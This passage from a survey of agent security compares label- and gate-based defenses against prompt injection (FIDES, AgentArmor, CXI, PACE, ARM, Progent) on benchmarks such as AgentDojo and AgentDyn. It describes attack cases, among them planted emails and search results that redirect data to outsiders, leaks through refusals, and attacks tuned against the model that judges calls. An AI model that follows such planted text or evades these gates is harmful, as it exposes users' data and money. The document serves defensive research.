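The labels support two rules:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the choice of tool and the arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

Nobody can tell which parts of its context a language model used, so the basic version of the system treats all output as depending on the entire context. After the model reads one untrusted email, all its later output is untrusted.

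In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outsider. If labels are added to an ordinary agent loop, the model's output is labeled untrusted once it reads that email. The gate blocks the message to the outsider, but it also blocks the summary for the manager, because both calls have the same label.

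FIDES avoids this by adapting Willison's dual-model scheme. It replaces each untrusted email field with a variable name but, unlike Willison's scheme, leaves the trusted fields visible to the planner. A quarantined model writes the summary, which FIDES stores in another variable, labeled untrusted. The planner can still send that variable's contents to the manager, because the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted and the tool's policy allows an untrusted message body.

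The second rule can still block legitimate actions. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers in their tests. Suppose two coworkers wrote to both the user and the manager, while the attacker wrote only to the user. The manager may read the first two emails but not the third, so the agent could not send the manager a summary of all three. A stranger could therefore block the report just by sending the user an email that matches the search. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can rely on the trust rule alone, on the assumption that a disclosure chosen in a trusted context is intentional.

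The planner sometimes needs information from an email, such as whether it contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and the label then records that the answer carries a single bit. A policy may let that bit influence a consequential call because it is too small to contain an instruction. However, one bit is enough to choose between two branches, and many of the attacks on COBRA's dual-model rival needed only that.

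### How much work the labels block

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. The table shows the share of tasks completed in runs with no attacks and the number of successful attacks in separate runs.

| Version | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
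| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with the same checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

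Some of the failures were correct refusals. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the labels forbid.

Two things weaken the zeros as evidence. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Their labels were therefore certain to cover every place where an attack began, whereas a company would have to guess those places. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers discounted them after reading the logs, for reasons such as that the policy allowed the action or that the attack changed only some text.

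One banking task shows how much these checks depend on the labels. The user asks the agent to change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description from the planner but showed it the amount, which was labeled as trusted. The planner classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. Anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so in a case like this an outsider could influence a consequential call through data marked as trusted.

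FIDES has the same difficulty with invoices as SPA. The real invoice and the false one have the same label, so a policy can only allow both payments or block both.

### AgentArmor's reconstruction of the trace

Assuming that everything in the context influenced a call is safe, but it blocks many legitimate calls. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, instead try to work out which parts had an influence. Their system, developed at ByteDance, treats the agent's trace as a program and analyzes it as the agent runs:

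1. It builds a graph with nodes for the prompts, each tool name, each argument and each result.
2. A language model reads everything that came before a call, including the agent's stated reasoning. It identifies which earlier items led to the choice of tool and which supplied each argument.
3. A registry adds effects that the trace does not show, such as the local folder that `git_clone` creates.
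4. Ordinary code passes trust and secrecy labels along the arrows. If untrusted data reaches a node that requires trusted data, or secret data reaches a less secret place, AgentArmor ends the run.

If the user asks the agent to send a reminder to a meeting's attendees, the choice of `send_email` depends on the user's request, while the recipients' addresses depend on a search result. AgentArmor can therefore treat the call as the user's decision even though the agent has read other text. The basic version of FIDES would label the whole call untrusted.

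This approach preserves much more of the agent's work. In the main AgentDojo comparison, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73% to 72%. Under attack, the agent completed far fewer tasks (28% with GPT-4o and AgentDojo's most common style of attack) because AgentArmor stops the entire run. An attacker who only wants to stop the work could therefore succeed by triggering the defense.

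This flexibility depends on a language model to infer what influenced what. The checks in the last step are exact, but the graph they use may be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might exploit such errors to get past the defense. The analyzing model also reads the attacker's text, and the nine styles of attack in the test were designed to mislead the agent, not the analyzer.

In most of the remaining failures, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. For example, a user tells the agent to read `landlord-notices.txt` and do exactly what it says, but an attacker has written part of the file. AgentArmor has settings that forbid or allow this delegation. Forbidding it stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate tasks.

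### Separate authority for the value, the effect and the call

Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), a gate from July 2026, lets an agent use untrusted data without trusting all of it. It checks that each important argument of a proposed call comes from a source allowed to set it, that trusted code has approved the call's exact effect, and that the agent has permission to make the call now. All three checks must refer to the same record of the call.

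Suppose a coding agent reads a log from a failed test, which an attacker may have influenced. The gate treats text from the log differently depending on where the agent wants to use it:

| Text from the log | Proposed use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the failing file | The file to edit | Allow after checking that the path is valid and permitted |
| The same path | The target of an automated test run | Block |
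| The word "approved" | The approval status of a change | Block |
| An error message | A quotation in a comment | Allow as plain data |

A typed release is a value from an untrusted source that trusted code has checked and permitted in one field. Releasing a path as the file to edit does not permit that path in any other field. The quoted error message remains untrusted, so if a second agent reads the comment, that agent's gate treats the message as an attacker's text.

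The same method could solve much of the invoice problem. A payment gate could release an account number only if it matched the company's record for that supplier. The agent could then pay familiar suppliers automatically, and a person would have to approve a new or changed account. Praetor's exact-match guards work similarly but compare a value with past runs rather than with a record that someone maintains.

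The second question is about tools whose arguments are programs. In CXI, trusted code writes each shell command from a limited set of intentions, so CXI never runs a command taken directly from untrusted text. A policy also restricts the command's access to files, the network and other programs. This replaces an open-ended tool with a set of narrow ones, but the agent can no longer improvise commands.

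CXI works out exactly how a patch (a set of changes to a project's files) would change the repository. It rejects patches that touch forbidden files, disable automated tests or add scripts that run during installation. If a patch passes, the approval covers only that change to that version of the repository.

Each permission to make a call can be used only once. An attacker's log cannot make the agent repeat a database write, because the second write needs a new permission. Permission can also depend on the order of earlier calls, so this part of CXI enforces some of the same restrictions as an allowed-transition graph.

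Santos-Grueiro tested the gate on 400 repository tasks. The agent completed 231 of them safely, or 58%. Another 73 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, 61 because the gate had not authorized the effect, and 35 because the authorized change did not solve the task. Santos-Grueiro observed no escapes, meaning actions that ran without the required authority. The agent carried out authorized actions in 266 tasks, so the true escape rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence.

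An escape is a narrow kind of failure. Suppose the agent writes a patch that adds a security hole to a file it is permitted to edit, and the checking code does not recognize the hole. The patch does not count as an escape because the action has full authority, even though the next test run would execute the new code. CXI leaves such cases to the code that approves effects and to a sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach.

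A smaller test supports asking all three questions. A version that tracked only the sources of arguments blocked 12 of 20 attacks written for the test. Another gave each field its own permissions but didn't record which call permissions the agent had used, and it blocked 10. A third recorded the call permissions used but didn't check individual fields, and it blocked 8. The full gate blocked all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. Santos-Grueiro built the weaker versions, so they don't show how competing systems would perform.

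All this requires detailed policies. The tested policies covered 149 fields across 24 kinds of action, and the first audit found 18 problems, half of them serious. For example, some arguments that could run code had been classified as harmless data. Another problem was an approval given in ordinary language.

### Prompt Flow Integrity and PACE

Prompt Flow Integrity, by Kim and colleagues, uses less detailed rules. A trusted agent can use the powerful tools and sees reference numbers in place of untrusted data. A second agent reads the data but has fewer privileges. If untrusted data is about to reach a powerful tool, a guardrail checks whether this fits what the user wanted.

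The main measure in their tests is the share of tasks an agent completes while resisting attack. That share rose from 27.8% for an ordinary agent to 55.7% on AgentDojo, and from 2.6% to 67.8% on a benchmark of operating-system tasks where the agent uses a shell. No attack succeeded on either benchmark.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the check has to happen when the agent makes a call, not when someone installs the tool. An add-on's code might always send an email, while its written instructions tell the model what to put in it. If one version's instructions ask for a standard greeting and another's ask for a password, a reviewer who reads only the code can't tell the two apart, because the code is identical.

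PACE, from October 2026, runs two checks just before each tool call. One looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect and cuts it, usually by blocking the call. The other compares the call's concrete effects with what the user's request authorizes. In tests on eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It lowered the agent's task completion rate by at most three percentage points compared with no defense.

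The formal guarantee does not cover the version used in those tests. That version can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the effect check approves it, and this may reconnect the path. An attacker who adapted to the defense failed in all 30 attempts to cause an unauthorized effect, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Removing parts of the system in turn showed that most of the security came from checking effects.

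### Influence that labels do not record

Labels are easy to follow when a tool copies a value, but much harder through a model's reasoning. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches the web and normally runs code next. A planted search result claims that all findings must first go to a compliance address. The agent sends them there, so the search result has changed which tool the agent chose.

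NeuroTaint tests whether suspicious text influenced a tool call by replacing that text with neutral text and checking whether the agent would still have made the call. On 400 scenarios that its developers wrote, it scored 0.928 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed influences and false alarms. The developers' version of FIDES scored 0.522.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES. Cai and colleagues describe their version as looking for known paths between tools. But in Costa and colleagues' design, any output from a model that has read the search result is untrusted, so the gate would block the call to the compliance address regardless of why the model chose that address. Whole-context labels capture this kind of influence but overestimate it, which is why they block so much legitimate work. A designer who tries to be more precise, as AgentArmor does, risks missing some of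 that influence.

NeuroTaint analyzes logs after a run has finished, so it can find an attack but not prevent it. It would be more useful for correcting labels and policies than for replacing a gate.

Labels can also disappear when an agent saves data and uses it days later. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that stores a confidential revenue forecast in one session and puts it into a report in a later one. If the memory holds only the text, nothing marks the forecast as confidential in the later session. SPA avoids this by saving the labels with each result.

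Another gap in FIDES is that it controls what data a call contains but does not fully control what an observer can learn from the fact that the call happened. Suppose an agent visits a law firm's website only if a confidential contract contains a certain clause. Anyone reading the firm's visitor log could then infer that the clause is there. Costa and colleagues left this gap on purpose because closing it completely would mean forbidding almost every outside call after the agent had read anything secret, which they considered too restrictive.

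### What a refusal reveals

A blocked call can still leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack in which planted text tells an agent to read `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux stores scrambled passwords. The gate blocks the call, but the text then tells the agent to email the attacker that the file exists. The email contains nothing from the file, so no label connects the two calls.

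An attacker could have the agent try a long list of files or records and combine many such answers to learn which ones the organization protects. The attacker who recovered most of Praetor's graph from 100 trial calls used the same kind of leak.

Chinaei's gate, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), treats a refusal as an event that can influence what follows. It records the refused call, draws an arrow from it to the next call, and blocks that call as well. In a test of three hand-written attacks, ARM blocked the email about the password file and two attacks that used untrusted data. A simpler gate that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the run missed all three.

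This test did not use a language model or measure how often ARM blocks legitimate work. That rate could be high, because agents often respond to a refusal by trying another approach, and ARM would block that next attempt. As published, the algorithm would keep blocking attempts for the rest of the run, because each refusal would trigger the next. The software presumably does not work that way, since Chinaei writes that a leak can get through if the attacker waits a few steps.

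The password-file example is also weaker than it seems, because ARM refused the call based on the file's name and would have refused it even if the file had not existed. The refusal revealed the gate's rule but nothing about the computer. A leak is more serious when the decision depends on private information. For example, if a gate uses lists of permitted readers and blocks a contract from being sent to Ben, the refusal reveals that Ben is not on the list.

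A designer can reduce such leaks by returning the same short error for every refusal. The attacker then learns only that the gate blocked the call, not whether the record was missing or confidential. But the error also makes it harder for an honest agent to correct its mistake, because it omits the reason for the refusal.

### Whether this is still control-flow integrity

These systems keep CFI's check before each call but mostly replace its graph of allowed sequences. FIDES checks the labels on the current call, and Costa and colleagues mention rules about sequences only as a possible addition. AgentArmor builds a control-flow graph of what the agent has done, but its rules concern the flow of trusted and secret data. CXI comes closest to combining sequence rules with data checks, since its tickets can depend on earlier calls.

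The trust label on the choice of tool still serves CFI's original purpose of preventing an attacker's data from determining what runs next, and nobody has to predict the right order of calls. In the simplest form, the whole context has one label, and once the agent reads untrusted text, every later consequential call is blocked. Separate labels for each value can allow a payment to one account and block the same payment to another, which no graph of tool names can do.

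A comparable defense for programs, data-flow integrity, checks that each piece of data comes from a permitted place. In 2018, Ispoglou and colleagues knew of no practical version because tracking the data slowed programs too much. The slowdown matters much less for agents because ARM takes less than a millisecond to check a call, while the model may need several seconds to choose one.

The greater difficulty is tracking influence precisely. Each instruction in a program specifies which data it reads, but a language model's output doesn't reliably show what influenced its choice. Designers can assume that everything the model read influenced it and block some legitimate work, or they can estimate the influence and miss some attacks. Planner isolation partly avoids this tradeoff by keeping most untrusted text away from the model that selects the tools.

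For an agent that pays invoices or runs shell commands, checks on sources and effects are therefore more important than a graph of allowed transitions. The graph is still useful because labels can be wrong and some failures involve no untrusted data. If an agent that has read only trusted text skips a manager's approval before a payment, the label checks will pass, and only a rule about the sequence will stop the payment.

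## Testing the restrictions and counting their cost

Most published results for these gates come from their designers, and most of the attacks tested existed before the gates did. Such tests don't fully show how often an attacker who has studied a gate would get through it. They also tend to use short, predictable tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much legitimate work the gate would block in practice.

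### What a fair test needs

The attacker in the test should know the policy and adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested gates against fixed sets of attacks. Filters and specially trained models once looked strong in such tests, until attackers adapted to them. The protocol Narisetty and colleagues propose lets the attacker tune planted text against the gate in use, forge source labels where possible, try to deceive the person who approves actions, and learn from the gate's decisions.

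Recent proposals are still not tested against attacks adapted to their own checks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (November 2026) describes a graph in which each node is a goal with its own authorized tools, and an arrow means that one goal must come before another. The paper assumes an attacker who can make the agent propose any call, but its tests include no adapted attacks.

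Some of the test attacks should use only calls that the policy allows, because testing an attack that needs a forbidden tool mostly confirms that the software enforces its own rules. Sapien's designers came closest to a fair test when they asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes harm that results from a chain of individually harmless calls, though in those cases the attacker is the user. The benchmark has 644 attack cases in 28 simulated environments. In its tests, defenses designed for attacks in a single exchange did not reliably stop attacks that build up over many exchanges.

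The legitimate tasks should differ from those used to build the gate, because a graph or classifier fits the runs it was built from better than other work, as Agent-Sentry's results showed. The tasks should also be run without any attack, since either the attacker or the gate may cause an agent under attack to fail.

Researchers should repeat the runs and report how many attempts the attacker had. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding, where the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Researchers should also compare the gated model with the same model without a gate and with one restricted only by a list of permitted tools, to show how much of the protection comes from the gate's more elaborate rules.

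### An outside test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues met some of these requirements when they tested Progent, the gate whose rules a language model rewrites during the task. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every attack goal for that setting, and ran the whole test three times.

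In one condition, an undefended agent faced AgentDojo's standard attack. In another, the agent used Progent against the same attack. In the last, the attack was adapted to make the rule-writing model treat the harmful call as legitimate. The completion rates in the table come from runs with the standard attack.

| Setting | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adapted attack | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent |
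|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adapted attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model probably also made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. The 2.6% attack success rate may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to Progent.

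The differences between the two attacks also rest on very few cases. The Slack test had 40 attack cases per run, so 10.8% is between four and five successes per run and 4.2% is fewer than two. The three runs gave similar results, which shows that the measurement is stable. But they repeated the same tasks with the model at its least random setting, so other tasks might give different rates.

In the workspace setting, the undefended agent followed none of the planted instructions. Most of these tasks only required it to read and summarize, and the small model did nothing more. Including this setting lowers all the average attack success rates. For banking and Slack alone, the averages are about 39% without a defense, 6% with Progent, and 4% with Progent under the adapted attack.

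The workspace results are more useful for measuring how much the restrictions interfere with the agent's work. No attacks succeeded there even without Progent, yet the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Across the study, the defended runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because writing and updating the policies required extra calls.

This is limited evidence that Progent can withstand an attacker who adapts. The agent was weak, the adapted attack used a single template, and no attack was confined to tools that the policy already allowed. The rule-writing model could loosen its rules as well as tighten them, so the result depends on that model's judgment and not only on the gate. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools on the same principle, so they have an interest in a good result. However, they acknowledge the main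 gap and plan to study an attack confined to authorized actions next.

### AgentDyn's changing tasks

AgentDojo's tasks suit gates well because an agent can plan nearly all of them from the user's request. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that an agent cannot fully plan in advance, with 560 attack cases. The tasks involve shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and everyday errands. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools instead of 20.

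Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, an online shop may require the agent to enter an emailed one-time password to complete an order. The user never mentioned email, so a policy based only on the request might not let the agent read the inbox. A defense that ignores all outside instructions would also fail.

The table shows results for two of the twelve models. Tool Filter has a model choose the necessary tools before the task begins and removes the rest. DRIFT starts with a plan and limits on arguments, and a language model judges any departure from them.

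| Defense | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |

The completion rates are for runs without attacks. An agent that completes nothing also resists every attack, as CaMeL's zeros illustrate. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failures to the fixed program it writes at the start.

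Tool Filter failed for a similar reason. It removed tools that seemed unnecessary at first but the agent needed later. Progent can change its rules, but the model that writes them did not reliably set the right permissions for so many tools. Its mistakes accumulated during long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. With either model in the table, an agent using Progent completed none of the shopping tasks, which are the longest and offer the most tools.

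Defenses that don't restrict tool calls had mixed results. Repeating the user's request after every tool result did not reduce the number of tasks GPT-4o completed, but 31.2% of attacks still succeeded. PIGuard, a filter for detecting planted instructions, cut GPT-4o's completion rate to 10.0% because it also removed helpful instructions. Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, completed 55.0% of tasks, and 9.0% of attacks against it succeeded.

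AgentDyn is probably a harder test for gates than most real work, because every task requires a change of plan. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, the usual remedy for an unexpected step. Of the four gates in the table, DRIFT preserved the most work, and three of AgentDyn's six authors helped develop it. But even DRIFT lost more than 40% of the tasks that GPT-4o could otherwise complete, and about 60% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could.

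The attacks were a weaker test than the tasks because Li and colleagues used a standard template that was probably in newer models' training data. When they adapted the attacks to the benchmark's scenarios, the success rate against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.9% to 3.0%. They did not report how the gates performed against the adapted attacks.

### Attacks that improve with feedback

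*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses with attacks that a language model revised up to six times, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 attack cases from AgentDojo. ROPE records where each sensitive argument came from and blocks the call if it came from untrusted content.

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack success | Revised attack success |
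|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but missed more than a quarter of the revised ones. The gates held up much better. With four other models, the revised attacks succeeded against Progent between 0.5% and 4.6% of the time, and against CaMeL at most 1.8% of the time.

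Revising the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT with all five models, making it the least robust of the gates in this respect. Ma and colleagues explain that DRIFT relies on a language model to judge, during the task, whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request. An attacker can search for wording that this model accepts.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that cannot generate a call outside their policy. No adaptive attack succeeded when the policy was fixed in advance, but when a language model chose the policy, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios, though in none of the other three settings.

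How much the user leaves open also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues separate requests that state every detail from those that leave some arguments, or the action itself, to outside content. For example, "do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves the action open. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 43.3% of the time on fully stated requests and 87.5% of the time on requests that left the action open.

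Gates mostly narrowed this gap, but Progent was an exception when DeepSeek-v4-Flash was the agent. The revised attacks succeeded against Progent 4.6% of the time overall, but in 5 of 24 cases (20.8%) when the request left the action open.

Ma and colleagues also ran Progent on AgentDyn. In the everyday-errands setting, GPT-4o-mini with Progent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks, while 28.5% of the revised attacks succeeded. The policies interfered with legitimate work and still let attacks through, so adding restrictions does not guarantee more protection. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's task completion by only 3.5 percentage points on AgentDojo, but by 40 points on AgentDyn.

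AutoDojo does not test a fully informed attacker, since its attacker does not know which defense is in place. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and, to save money, revised the attacks against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test. An attacker who could practice on the real system would probably do better. Four of the six authors also developed ROPE. The results are good evidence that gates resist reworded attacks better than filters do, but weaker evidence about attackers who choose their calls to fit the policy.

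### Why a smaller graph may be no safer

Researchers sometimes describe a gate by how many moves it removes. CFI researchers used the same kind of measure, average indirect target reduction (AIR). If a program has S possible destinations and the graph allows t of them for a computed jump, the graph removes a fraction 1 − t/S of the destinations. AIR is the average of this fraction over all computed jumps.

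Burow and colleagues consider AIR a poor measure of security. Nearly every version of CFI scores above 99%, so the score does not help anyone choose between them. An attacker can also have plenty of options left despite a high score. In a library with 1.8 megabytes of code, a reduction of 99.9% still leaves 1,841 destinations.

Even a precise graph can leave a dangerous route open. *On the Effectiveness of Type-based Control Flow Integrity* (Mirzazade farkhani, Jafari and colleagues, 2018) studies a version of CFI that lets a function pointer call only functions with matching argument and return types. This restriction removed most destinations, and the functions an attacker would most want to call rarely had a matching type. The paper still demonstrates working attacks on two real servers, Nginx and Exim. Each attack redirected a pointer to a permitted function that led, through other functions,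 to a dangerous one.

Praetor's main figure for its graph is of the same kind as AIR. Dang reports an 88% reduction in possible next calls for an agent with 15 tools, because an average of 1.8 calls remain available at each point:

1 − 1.8/15 = 0.88

The average does not show which calls remain, and an attacker may need only one, such as `send_email` just after the agent has read the customer database.

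The average also doesn't show whether some states allow far more calls than others. Suppose an agent with 15 tools could run under either of two graphs, each with ten states that all allow different sets of calls. In the first, every state allows two calls. In the second, nine states allow one call each and the tenth allows eleven. Both graphs average two calls per state, a reduction of 87%, but an attacker who reaches the tenth state in the second graph can use most of the agent's tools.

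Burow and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes such cases. They divide the number of distinct sets of permitted destinations by the size of the largest set, so a higher score is better. The first graph scores 10/2 = 5 and the second 10/11, or about 0.9. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and suggest that a better one would also account for whether an attacker can easily reach a set and whether the set contains dangerous functions.

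They call analysis by a human attacker the gold standard, but it took too much work to repeat for every program. Agents have far fewer tools than a program has functions, and Sapien's designers have already automated part of the search. A designer could list seriously harmful outcomes, such as a payment to a stranger, and report how many an attacker could cause through permitted calls. That figure would be more informative than the share of arrows removed.

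### What a wrong block costs

A gate that rarely makes mistakes on single calls can still disrupt many tasks. If it wrongly blocks each legitimate call with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong block in a task of n calls is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.5% and n = 50, this chance is 22%. The table shows how quickly it grows with the length of the task.

| Legitimate calls wrongly blocked | 7-call task | 50-call task | 200-call task |
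|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 30% | 92% | Over 99% |

Seven calls is about the average length of an AgentDyn task. The last row uses the upper limit that Bhattarai and Vu proposed for blocked legitimate calls. That limit would be much too high for long tasks. For 99% of 50-call tasks to have no wrongly blocked calls, a gate could block only about one legitimate call in 5,000.

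Real mistakes are not independent. If a learned graph lacks one transition, every task that needs it fails and the rest are unaffected, so the same number of wrong blocks may disrupt fewer tasks than if they were independent. An agent can sometimes recover from a block by another permitted route. But Progent's results on AgentDyn suggest that mistakes can make later mistakes more likely, since each bad update to the policy leaves the agent with fewer useful tools.

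CFI can also stop legitimate programs. Burow and colleagues found that one version of Clang's CFI reported violations in three standard benchmark programs until someone patched the programs. A developer can find such a problem in testing and fix it once, because the program's code stays the same. An agent may make a new sequence of tool calls each time it runs, so testing catches fewer of the legitimate calls that CFI would block.

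Burow and colleagues measured average slowdowns in the low single-digit percentages for recent compiler-based versions of CFI, and they cite a survey which found that defenses with more than 10% overhead rarely come into wide use. Checking each tool call at a gate easily stays below 10%, but having a model write and update the rules may not. For most agents, the tasks that the restrictions keep them from finishing are likely to be a bigger drawback than the overhead.

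Blocking legitimate calls also creates work for people. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks of 50 calls each, one task contains an attack, and the gate wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate calls. About 2,200 tasks will have at least one false alarm. A person who reviews every blocked call is likely to start approving them without reading them closely, and may approve the attacker's call.

Whether a gate is worth using depends on the model it is used with. On AgentDyn, Progent reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate by about 36 percentage points and its share of completed tasks by about 47. If every task contained an attack, the gate would be worth using as long as the harm from a successful attack was at least 1.3 times the value of a completed task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted nearly all the attacks without the gate, the harm would have to be about 80 times that value.

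Most tasks contain no attack. If one in a thousand does, a successful attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have to cost about 80,000 times what a completed task is worth for the restrictions to be worthwhile, or $800,000 for a $10 task. Stronger attacks would lower that figure. It would be about $180,000 if attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time, as the adapted attacks did, and Progent stopped all of them. An agent could cause a loss that large if it can make large payments, but not if it only books meeting rooms.
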